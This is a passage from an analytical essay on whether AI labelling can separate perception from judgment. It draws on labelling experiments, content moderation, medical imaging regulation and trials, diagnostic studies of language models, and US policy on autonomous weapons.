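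The two conditions produced different violations, although applying a rule like this takes no skill and should give the same result in both. For the average item, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. Some of that difference is chance. If 20 percent of people would call an outfit a violation however they were asked, two groups of 20 people would still differ by about 10 points on average. The direction of the difference is better evidence, because chance would be equally likely to favor either condition. Under all four codes, the descriptive condition produced more violations, by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets.

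Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The share with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5 percent for comments to 37.8 percent for meals. Chance alone can produce a significant difference in up to 5 percent of items, so the figure for comments shows little by itself, but the figure for meals is far too high to be chance. Among the meals people disagreed about most, the share was 63 percent.

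The researchers ran a third condition to test whether the normative group labelled items differently because it knew more about the situation. A sleeveless top, for example, could count as high skin exposure in an office but not at a party, and only the normative group knew that an office was involved. In the third condition, people labelled features after hearing, for example, that the question was whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The difference from the normative condition remained, and for comments it grew from about 4 percent of items to about 10 percent. Changing the order of the questions, or asking whether an item complied instead of whether it broke the rule, had no significant effect.

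These results count against the scheme "perceive the facts, then apply the rule" because the people who knew the rule also reported different facts. For 11 of the 12 features, they were less likely to say the feature was there, rather than, for example, reporting an aggressive dog and then excusing it.

One explanation, which Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, is that people may demand stronger evidence before finding a violation (in signal detection terms, a stricter criterion) because the consequences of a mistake are worse. Misdescribing a dog is only a factual error, but wrongly finding a violation could deny someone a home for their dog. If this fully explains the gap, a developer could keep the descriptive labels and correct for it by requiring more labellers to agree before anything counts as a violation. However, because the gap was more than twice as large for some codes as for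 others, the developer would have to collect verdicts to determine the size of the correction, and would then no longer be working from the facts alone.

The researchers also trained models on each set of labels and tested them against the verdicts people gave when they knew the rule. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate under all four codes and wrongly found violations more often. The loss in accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or throwing away at least half of the data. For comments, better labels improved accuracy more than twice as much as switching to a larger model did.

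It is less clear which labels were right. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the verdicts as correct because the aim of such a system is to reproduce human judgments. Someone could reply that a dog's size doesn't depend on the rule, and that people who stop seeing a dog as large once they know the rule are bending the rule. The descriptive labels might be better for a landlord who cares about treating tenants alike.

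The result has other limits. The researchers hired members of the public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to do the labelling, and the codes were fictional, so the labels had no consequences for anyone. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary photographs. They didn't define "large" either. An inspector with a scale and a limit of 20 kilograms would probably report the same dog as over the limit whether or not she knew what the limit was for. The experiment shows that the division fails when untrained people judge vague features, and many real rules use vague features.

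The study also does not support leaving judgment to people. The model trained on verdicts predicted them best, and the researchers recommend training on verdicts. A developer who follows that advice gives the machine the task of judgment as well as perception.

### The same gap in language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with language models as the labellers, but newer studies come close. Practice has also changed since 2023. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how a platform can now put its written policy into a language model's instructions instead of training a model on thousands of labelled posts.

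Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tried this on posts from the social network Bluesky. Human annotators judged 2.7 percent of a random sample of 1,000 posts unsafe. Models given only short definitions of the labels again flagged far more posts than people did. Giving them detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the number of flags and brought the models closer to the annotators. The extra context probably helped here because the models got dozens of specific rules, while Balagopalan and colleagues added only a phrase about the purpose of the labels.

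Even with the full policy, the models disagreed about how to apply thick words. Gemma 4 sometimes labelled a post "rude" that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. When Majumdar and colleagues asked the models for policy passages supporting their labels, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude", while Qwen more often cited the exceptions.

The label "aggressive" also causes problems. In *A³Bench* (2026), a test of how models understand aggressive behaviour in videos, most models correctly answered 78 to 90 percent of questions about clips that contained aggression. On clips without any, most scored near or below 60 percent because they reported aggression anyway. A person reviewing clips that such a model had labelled "aggressive" would often be starting from a false accusation.

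Older models could also recommend action much more often than they reported the fact that would justify it. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed three models 928 doorbell-camera videos and asked, separately, whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. Claude 3 Sonnet's responses reported a crime 12 percent of the time and recommended calling the police 44 percent of the time. Gemini 1.0 never gave a definite "yes" to the question about crime but recommended calling the police in 46 percent of its responses. Human annotators saw an actual or attempted theft or break-in in 39 percent of the videos.

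Balagopalan and colleagues found the reverse in people, who were more reluctant to give a verdict than to report a feature. The comparison is loose, since it can be sensible to call the police about someone who hasn't committed a crime yet. These models are also far out of date now. But a homeowner who took "no crime" to mean "no need for the police" would have predicted the models' recommendations badly.

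The best evidence on the other side comes from *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026). Their system does what Balagopalan and colleagues warn against. A language model breaks a rule into small yes-or-no questions about an image, other tools answer them, and a program combines the answers with "and", "or" and "not". Kim and colleagues compared this system with a model that read the whole rule and gave a verdict directly. The tests covered food safety, building sites, social media posts and advertisements. The rule-splitting system had an average F1 score of 0.79, and the direct model 0.52. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations a system catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Images of things like blood or protests led the direct model to report false violations of the social media rules 15.5 percent of the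 time, compared with 3.2 percent for the rule-splitting system.

So splitting the rule reduced false violations for machines, although it had increased them for people. Part of the improvement may come from better perception, because the split system had tools for detecting objects, measuring depth and reading text that the direct approach lacked. But it also beat other systems that used visual tools, so the way it divided the rule probably helped too.

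Kim and colleagues' own example makes it hard to accept their description of the small questions as "value-neutral". Until 2022, the British advertising code asked whether a gambling advertisement appealed more to under-18s than to adults. The revised code asks whether it appeals strongly to under-18s, whatever adults think of it. An online casino's cartoon mascot was acceptable under the old test but broke the new one. When the rule changed, the system needed a new question about the same picture. That question, "does this character strongly appeal to children?", is about as thick as "is this dog aggressive?" Splitting a rule into small questions can make a verdict more accurate and easier to check, but the questions still come from the rule.

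### A severity grade for knees

Even a label that contains no praise or blame can include a decision about what matters. Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint, from X-rays. The standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, summarises the visible damage. American studies repeatedly found that Black patients reported more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Many researchers concluded that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress.

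In 2021 a team of computer scientists, economists and health researchers tested that conclusion by changing the label. They used X-rays from 4,172 people who had or were at high risk of osteoarthritis, and trained a neural network to predict from the image alone how much pain each patient reported in each knee. They then checked its predictions on patients whose X-rays had not been used in training.

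Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on the pain scale. Among patients with the same standard grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9 percent of the original gap. Among patients for whom the network predicted the same pain, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43 percent. Much of the unexplained pain therefore had a source that was visible in the knee but left out of the grade.

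The network predicted pain better than the grade did even among Black patients alone, so inferring race from the X-rays, which it might have done, would not fully explain its advantage. Its predictions also explained more than the grades did when the researchers sorted them into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, so the advantage did not come just from a finer scale. A network trained without any Black patients closed much less of the gap.

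The radiologists read the X-rays correctly, using a scale that other doctors had developed decades earlier in white British populations. That scale already contained a decision about which kinds of damage count. The decision affects treatment, since patients with higher grades are more likely to get a new knee. If surgeons selected patients by severe pain and the network's measure instead of severe pain and the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11 to 22 percent. The researchers call this speculative, because they didn't observe how surgeons decide.

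Pain isn't a neutral label either. It is a sensible target for deciding whose pain to relieve with surgery, but it could be a poor one for deciding whose joint will fail soonest. Both measures also leave most of the variation in pain unexplained, and the researchers couldn't tell which features the network was using. But the study does show that a label can be accurate by its own definition and still omit something its user needs to know.

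### What a later judge cannot recover

A label groups cases together, and a person who receives only the label cannot separate them again. This is the main problem with premise 2, the claim that a person who receives the machine's report has what they need to judge.

Suppose a roadside camera reports two trucks as "vehicle", though one carries flour and the other carries smuggled ammunition. A guard further along the road sees only the reports and has to decide which trucks to search. Because the reports are identical, any method the guard uses to turn a report into a decision must give the same decision for both trucks, whether the guard is wise or careless. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves more generally that anything an agent works out from what it perceives must be the same for two inputs it perceives as the same.

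The loss can be large. Suppose 100 trucks pass, 10 of them carry ammunition, and missing one of those is 20 times as bad as a needless search. If the guard searches every truck, 90 of the searches are needless. Searching none is as bad as 200 needless searches, and searching some at random falls in between. A guard who hears only "vehicle" therefore does best to search them all. But suppose the camera's image showed that 70 of the trucks had open backs full of sacks, and that all the ammunition was in the 30 closed ones. A guard who knew this would search only those 30, and only 20 of the searches would be needless. Every report of "vehicle" was true, but reporting that instead of "open truck" or "closed truck" led to 70 more needless searches.

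A calibrated score doesn't help, because the guard is unsure what is inside each truck. The camera could correctly assign a 99 percent probability that each truck is a vehicle without reducing that doubt.

Human rules often depend on details of this kind. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave people and language models short stories about rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner introduced to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. One visitor brings a noisy dog, another a well-behaved service dog, and a third a squawking parrot. Both people's and models' ratings of whether each visitor had broken the rule depended on its purpose as well as its wording. A detector that reports "dog" gives the same output for the noisy dog and the service dog, and none for the parrot.

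But a report has to leave some things out to be useful. The guard, for example, doesn't need to know the colour of the trucks. Premise 2 is true whenever the categories preserve every difference that matters to the decision. Someone has to predict which differences will matter, and that depends on the rule the judge will later apply and how the judge will weigh the consequences. The prediction can also go out of date. A company that had stored only "doesn't appeal more to children than to adults" for each of its casino advertisements would have had to look at them again to check them against the 2022 code.

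### Passing on the image as well

One reply is that a well-designed system passes on more than the label. It can give the judge the image, the score and a description of what is uncertain. Radiologists who use screening software already see the whole mammogram along with the software's marks. With that information, the judge can tell the two trucks apart, so the argument about them no longer applies.

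Experiments with models suggest that a rich report can be enough, at least for an easy question. In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose and justify the most appropriate action in everyday situations, using either a video or another model's written description. GPT-4o got both parts right 39.8 percent of the time with the video and 21.0 percent with the description. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) found almost no loss when they asked models whether a security operator needed to look at a clip. A language model that read descriptions of the scene, lists of objects and sounds, and transcripts of speech had an F1 score of 0.967, against 0.968 for a different model that watched and listened to the clip. The two studies don't really conflict, because the 2026 models are much stronger and recognising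 violence is easier than choosing between a polite action and a helpful one. In both studies, though, the report contained more than a bare label like "vehicle".

Making information available doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. Mokhtari and colleagues also tested a version in which the language model had to look up the same observations with search tools instead of reading them all at once, and its F1 was 0.032 lower. On 12 of the 27 violent clips it missed, it had retrieved all the evidence that the successful version relied on, and on 11 more it had retrieved some of it. Sometimes it stopped searching before it reached the incident, and sometimes it read the evidence but still classified the clip as non-violent. A busy person who has to click to open an image could easily make the same mistakes.

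The doubt a system passes on may also be about the wrong thing. One clip in the same study shows a dead whale bursting as someone cuts it open. The dataset labels it "explosion", one of its categories of violence, but both human annotators answered "unsure" because nobody was in danger. They doubted whether such an explosion matters, so a system could classify the clip as an explosion with high confidence and have no uncertainty to report.

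The knee study shows a deeper weakness in the reply. Radiologists had the complete X-rays all along, and the images contained signs of pain that the standard grade ignored. The radiologists missed those signs because they had been trained to look for something else. A judge who has the full image can notice what the label left out, but may not if they learned to see it through the same categories.

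Finally, somebody has to decide which images a person sees. Mokhtari and colleagues built their systems for operators who can't watch everything. If the software flags 50 clips out of 10,000, the operator can examine those 50 carefully. For the other 9,950, the operator has only the software's label, "nothing here", so in practice that label is also the decision.

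## Detection, diagnosis and treatment in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, and it has had to draw the line between perception and judgment for one kind of software after another. Its definitions for software that reads scans are in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

Computer-aided detection, or CADe, marks places on an image that may be abnormal. Computer-aided diagnosis, or CADx, characterises a spot already found, for instance by estimating how likely it is to be cancer. Triage software flags scans that look urgent so that doctors can read them first. A fourth category combines detection and diagnosis, and would suit a product like Transpara, which marks and scores regions of a mammogram.

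| Category | What the doctor gets | What it asserts | What the definition rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADe | Marks on the image | This place may be abnormal | Replacing the radiologist's review, triage, recommending a diagnosis |
| CADx | Information about a spot | This spot looks suspicious, or doesn't | Making the diagnosis or deciding on the patient's care |
| Combined CADe and CADx | Marks and information | Something is here, and it looks like this | Replacing a complete review or the doctor's clinical judgment |
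| Triage | An alert about a whole scan | This scan should not wait | Pointing to a location, removing scans from the queue |

All four definitions leave the decisions to a doctor. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved detection software for mammograms from class III, which has the strictest requirements, to class II. Makers of the software still have to show that doctors read scans better with it than without it. This requirement is sensible, but it treats a mark as something that changes a doctor's judgment, which fits badly with the neutral report in premise 1.

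### Testing the borders

The border between CADe and CADx is less clear than the table suggests. Detection software typically marks a region only if its score passes a threshold, so a mark already means that the region is worth a look. If the manufacturer also shows the doctor the score, the product starts to characterise the region and moves towards CADx. Without the score, the product only directs attention, but the doctor has to accept the manufacturer's threshold. CADe can therefore settle more of the judgment in advance than CADx, even though its role sounds more modest.

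Triage software shortens some patients' waits by lengthening others'. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes over each scan, and the software moves a flagged scan from 20th place in the queue to first. The radiologist gets to it 190 minutes sooner, but each of the 19 scans it passed waits ten minutes longer, so the total waiting time doesn't change. This is worthwhile if the flagged patient has a collapsed lung and the others have sore ankles. But if the software misses a stroke in the scan at the front of the queue and flags 12 scans behind it, the patient with the stroke waits two hours longer.

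The regulation doesn't treat triage as a decision about the patients who wait. Triage software is not allowed to remove a scan from the queue, and the usual standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". The rule's example of evidence that triage works is faster review of the prioritised scans, with no mention of the delay to the others.

Until a doctor opens the scan, they have little to judge the alert by. In the FDA's description, triage software gives no information from its analysis except the triage and the notification. This limit stops companies from selling detection software under the triage rules, but it also means the doctor gets a conclusion without the evidence for it.

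Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, a cleared product, comes about as close to pure reporting as triage can. It flags chest X-rays that may show air or fluid around a lung, but it sends no alert and does not reorder the queue, according to a summary published by the consultancy Innolitics. The radiologist decides whether to read a flagged X-ray first and make other patients wait longer.

Some newer products estimate future risk instead of marking something visible. In November 2026 the FDA cleared Mammo Risk, which uses a 3D mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of getting breast cancer within five years, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026). A radiologist can look at a marked lump and disagree with the mark, but with a risk estimate there is no lump to examine, and an individual woman's result takes years to check.

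### Advice that needs no clearance

Software that advises doctors without analysing images can avoid these rules altogether. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress decided that some decision-support software, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides, is not a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the law. To escape regulation, software must meet four criteria:

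1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

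The FDA's examples show how much depends on the first criterion:

| Software the FDA does not regulate, or does not intend to | Software the FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Flags a low potassium result when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin | Works out the potassium level from the chemical signal in the test |
| Suggests more frequent mammograms, based on family history, earlier results and a gene test | Marks a spot on the mammogram |
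| Drafts a treatment plan, including drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment | Drafts the same plan but also analyses a PET scan of the patient |
| Proposes a diagnosis from the findings a radiologist has written down | Produces those findings from the image |

In each row, the software on the left does something closer to judgment and faces less regulation. The regulatory line depends on the software's input, so a program that reads a scan and recommends a treatment counts as a device because it reads the scan.

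An unregulated program can use the output of a regulated one as its input. The FDA counts a statement such as "twelve CAD annotations are present" as medical information. Once detection software has turned an image into that statement, another program can analyse the statement and recommend what to do without counting as a medical device. The second program treats the twelve marks as a fact about the patient, although another manufacturer's software, with a stricter threshold, might have produced only five.

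The FDA issued its current interpretation on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. National Law Review noted that it did so without asking for public comment. Software that gives one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, still fails the third criterion. But the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) said that support for urgent decisions no longer counts against software under the third criterion, though it still does under the fourth.

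The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls these updates "incremental". But the exception for a single option is odd, because the doctor is supposed to decide whether a patient has only one appropriate treatment. Now a software developer has to decide this in advance, for a whole class of patients, to find out whether the product needs clearance.

US law also regulates some advisory software as a medical device. Software that warns of sepsis is a device because a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the warning. Software that advises patients directly is also a device. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests next steps after a mammogram works only from written records, but it is still a device because the doctor can't see which variables drove its suggestions. With those exceptions, US law regulates perception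 more strictly than advice.

### Whether a doctor can check the advice

To justify treating image software as a device, the FDA says only that such products "have been regulated as devices for many years". The most plausible reason for the rule is that doctors can check an argument the software gives, but not how it interprets an image. If software warns against a beta-blocker because the patient has asthma, the doctor can confirm the asthma and look up whether it makes the drug dangerous. If a neural network scores a lump at 85, the doctor can look at the lump but can't follow the steps from the pixels to the number. The fourth criterion applies this idea to advice, so it would make sense for the first to rest on it too.

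The distinction suits software that looks things up in guidelines, but it suits software that has learned from data much less well. The FDA accepts machine learning as a basis for recommendations if the developer describes the method, the data and the test results in plain language, and if the output includes relevant facts about the patient. A doctor can learn from this that a program usually works without learning why it ranked one drug above another in a particular case. A language model will readily give a reason, but the reason may have little to do with how it arrived at the recommendation. By contrast, a radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram fairly easily, because the radiologist has the same image and knows where to look.

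Doctors may not check a recommendation even when they can. The FDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. But its fourth criterion concerns only whether the software enables a review, so a product doesn't become a device because a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. Experiments on radiologists show that the worry about automation bias is realistic.

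Regulating by input also doesn't account for how much harm an error can do. A false mark usually leads to a second look or another test, while the wrong drug can injure the patient directly. The exclusion of urgent decisions covers some of the dangerous cases, but many treatments that can cause harm aren't urgent.

Other critics think the FDA regulates advice too much. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), some, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, said the 2022 version of the guidance added conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute and held back useful products.

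There is a good case for the first criterion because it protects patients from bad image analysis. But it was better at separating what a doctor can check from what a doctor can't when most advice came from written rules. A language model that recommends treatment from a patient's records may now be harder to check than software that circles a lump in an image.

### What the software decided in a Swedish trial

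In a Swedish trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared screening supported by the AI software Transpara with the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The researchers randomly assigned women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022 (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, exams that Transpara gave its top score of 10 went to two radiologists, and nearly all the others went to one. The radiologists could also see the software's scores and its marks on suspicious exams.

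| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |
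| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The AI group had 12 percent fewer. With so few cases, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept anything up to 20 percent more, so HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) correctly reports that the new system was no worse. The trial did not establish that it was better on this measure.

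Mammography screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are the hardest to read, screening found 71.1 percent of the cancers with AI and 60 percent without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

The value of the extra detection depends on what those cancers were. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the groups were large and randomly assigned, they should have started with about the same number of tumours. The other group therefore probably had around 65 similar cancers that were still undiagnosed at the end of the trial. The next round of screening will find some of these, when they may be harder to treat, but others might never cause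 any trouble.

The figure of 80.5 percent counts both kinds as successes, because every tumour gets the same label, "cancer". If all 65 had been harmless and we left them out, screening with AI would have found 273 of 355 cancers, or 77 percent, and the improvement would be about 3 percentage points instead of nearly 7. That is the most pessimistic case, and the true improvement is probably somewhere between the two.

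Radiologists decided whom to recall, and at least one looked at every mammogram, but the software's score determined whether a second one did. A second reader can catch what the first missed, and about nine women in ten did not get one because of their score. How much attention a patient should get is a judgment, and the threshold that determined it here had little to do with medicine. A score of 10 only marks the most suspicious tenth of exams, so giving those a second reader reflects how much of the radiologists' time the programme's organisers wanted to use.

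The trial doesn't show whether the software perceives better than a radiologist, because it compared one or two radiologists using the software with two working without it. It also can't separate the effect of the software's marks from the effect of choosing which exams get two readers. The reduction in reading does not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so halving the reading would leave some mammograms unread by a radiologist.

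### Scans that no radiologist reads

On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a CE certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms by itself, which allows it to sell the product in the European Union. According to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, the software may do this only in organised screening, so it can't clear women who come in with symptoms, and at least one radiologist still reads every exam that it doesn't clear. Vara credits the certificate more to the safety system around the model than to the model itself, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*, also mentions a system for monitoring the software's accuracy. Constantin points out that the company's main study tested a different way of using the product.

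An earlier permission of this kind covered chest X-rays. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit got a CE mark for ChestLink, which on its own issues reports for chest X-rays that show no abnormalities.

Calling a mammogram "clearly normal" also requires a threshold, even though the phrase sounds purely descriptive. Suppose software clears half of 100,000 mammograms, and that half includes 6 of the 600 women with cancer. No radiologist reads the cleared scans, which saves 100,000 readings in a programme that uses two readers per scan. Radiologists might have missed some of those six cancers too, since pairs of radiologists missed about a quarter of the cancers in the Swedish trial. Whoever sets the threshold still has to decide how many delayed diagnoses are acceptable for that much saved time, and no radiologist later reconsiders that decision for an individual woman.

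None of the four US categories would allow this. CADe may not replace a radiologist's review, and triage software may not take a scan out of the queue. But the FDA has allowed software to work without a specialist elsewhere. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. No eye specialist has to interpret the photographs, and the result is an instruction to refer the patient to a specialist or to test again in 12 months. The software therefore both detects the damage and recommends the next step. The task is unusually well suited to automation because it concerns one disease and has only two useful answers.

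US companies are developing software that writes the radiologist's report on an X-ray. Aidoc's product would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings on chest X-rays, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company statement from November, describes software that also drafts radiology reports. The FDA has given both products "breakthrough" status, which brings faster and closer attention from the agency but does not permit their sale. A doctor would still have to approve a preliminary report, but would start from the software's decisions about which findings are worth mentioning.

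### General-purpose models on written cases

The products above each do one narrow task. A general-purpose language model can suggest a diagnosis from a written case, and a multimodal one, which takes images as well as text, can also analyze the scan. A multimodal model allows a fairer test of premise 3 because it can attempt both tasks.

People have written programs to diagnose patients since the 1970s, but language models have done far better than earlier programs when compared with doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders gave points for the final diagnosis, the evidence for and against each possibility, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with their usual reference sources had a median score of 74 percent, and doctors who could also use GPT-4 scored 76 percent.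 GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

Much of that test was about diagnosis, which economists would call prediction. A second trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), came closer to testing judgment. In it, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage patients, including some where the right choice depended on weighing risks and on what the patient wanted. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. Expert doctors wrote the scoring guide, so a high score means agreeing with experts about what matters. Even so, these results count against the view that models can only perceive.

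Written cases usually make diagnosis easier, because the writer knows the answer and includes the facts that point to it. Nori and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tried to remove that help by turning 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that began with a short summary. The doctor or model had to ask for each further fact or test, and each test had a price. OpenAI's o3 model got 79 percent of the cases right, and a Microsoft system built around o3 got 85.5 percent. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20 percent. The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they were generalists facing rare diseases from every specialty and couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague as they would at work.

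In the most realistic comparison, Brodeur and colleagues gave a model and two experienced doctors the records of real patients in a Boston emergency department, as they stood at each stage of care (*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*). When patients had just arrived and the records were shortest, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, and the doctors did so in roughly half. Nobody had tidied up the records for the test, but nurses and doctors had already examined the patients and written down what they saw, so the model was reasoning from other people's perception.

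### The same models on scans

AI models did much worse than doctors on images. Radiology's Last Exam, which Datta and colleagues released in September 2025, contains 50 difficult scans to diagnose without a list of options. Qualified radiologists got 83 percent right and trainees got 45 percent. GPT-5, the best model, got 30 percent, and o3, which had easily beaten doctors on written cases, got 23 percent.

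These two tests used different cases and different doctors, so the difference between 79 and 23 percent doesn't measure the gap exactly. A 2024 study by Horiuchi and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same 106 cases of bone, joint and muscle disease for both written descriptions and images. GPT-4 got 43 percent right from written descriptions of the images, about the same as a trainee radiologist. The version of GPT-4 that accepts images got only 8 percent right when given the images instead of the descriptions. GPT-4 could therefore diagnose many of these patients once a radiologist had described the images.

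High scores on image questions can hide this weakness. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that combined an image with text. It answered 82 percent correctly, slightly more than the doctors. But over a third of its correct answers came with an explanation that contained an error, most often about what the image showed. In those cases, the text and answer options were apparently enough to reach the correct answer. A hospital that used the model on scans without text would therefore see lower accuracy than this score.

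General-purpose models up to 2025 reasoned about a case much better than they read the scan, which is the reverse of the order in premise 3. That gap has been closing fast. In November 2025, two months after the exam's release, the same laboratory tested Google's new Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 51 percent, above the trainees but still below the qualified radiologists. Several generations of models have followed, so that result is a poor guide to how far current models are from the radiologists. A hard scan is probably still harder for current models than a good written description of it, if only because whoever wrote the description has already done part of the work.

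The poor scores are also weak evidence about machine vision in general, since specialised software was finding cancers in Sweden years before GPT-5 failed most of this exam. The two kinds of software are starting to merge. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a detection product for chest X-rays built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, according to *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). A hospital can already connect such a detector to a language model that reads its findings and suggests a treatment. Under the Cures Act, the detector would need clearance, but the language model might not.

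## From a detected object to a lawful target

The FDA decides whether to regulate medical software mostly by its inputs, while the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons starts with the use of force. Both exclude a good deal of advisory software, which in war can help choose what to attack.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have controls they can understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

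The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and neither do some supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a base or a ship.

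In a statement to the Washington news site NOTUS, reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cited the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe current practice, but it goes further than the directive, which sets out a procedure for approving weapons that work without an operator.

Nobody has officially defined "appropriate levels". The United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. That argument has some merit, since a ship's crew under attack by a dozen missiles has no time to discuss each one. But with a standard this loose, an officer can't tell whether ten seconds of thought about a target was enough.

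The term "specific target group" is also imprecise. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, software determines which tanks count as part of the group the commander chose.

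The directive's largest gap is that it covers only weapons. It leaves out software that searches surveillance video, ranks targets or drafts a plan of attack. If an officer sends a missile to coordinates that such software suggested, a person has selected the target, so the missile needs no senior review. The directive's clause on human judgment applies to the missile, even though the software may have done much of the analysis behind the choice of target.

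In 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September. Public reports don't make clear whether the Pentagon has finished. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would close part of the gap by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the draft doesn't explain what that judgment would involve, so the bill would extend the phrase to planning without clarifying it.

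After a week of UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Cheap prediction and costly judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes people more important in war. Their argument draws on an economic model, which Goldfarb helped to develop, that treats prediction and judgment as complements, so when AI lowers the cost of prediction, good data and clear judgment become more valuable.

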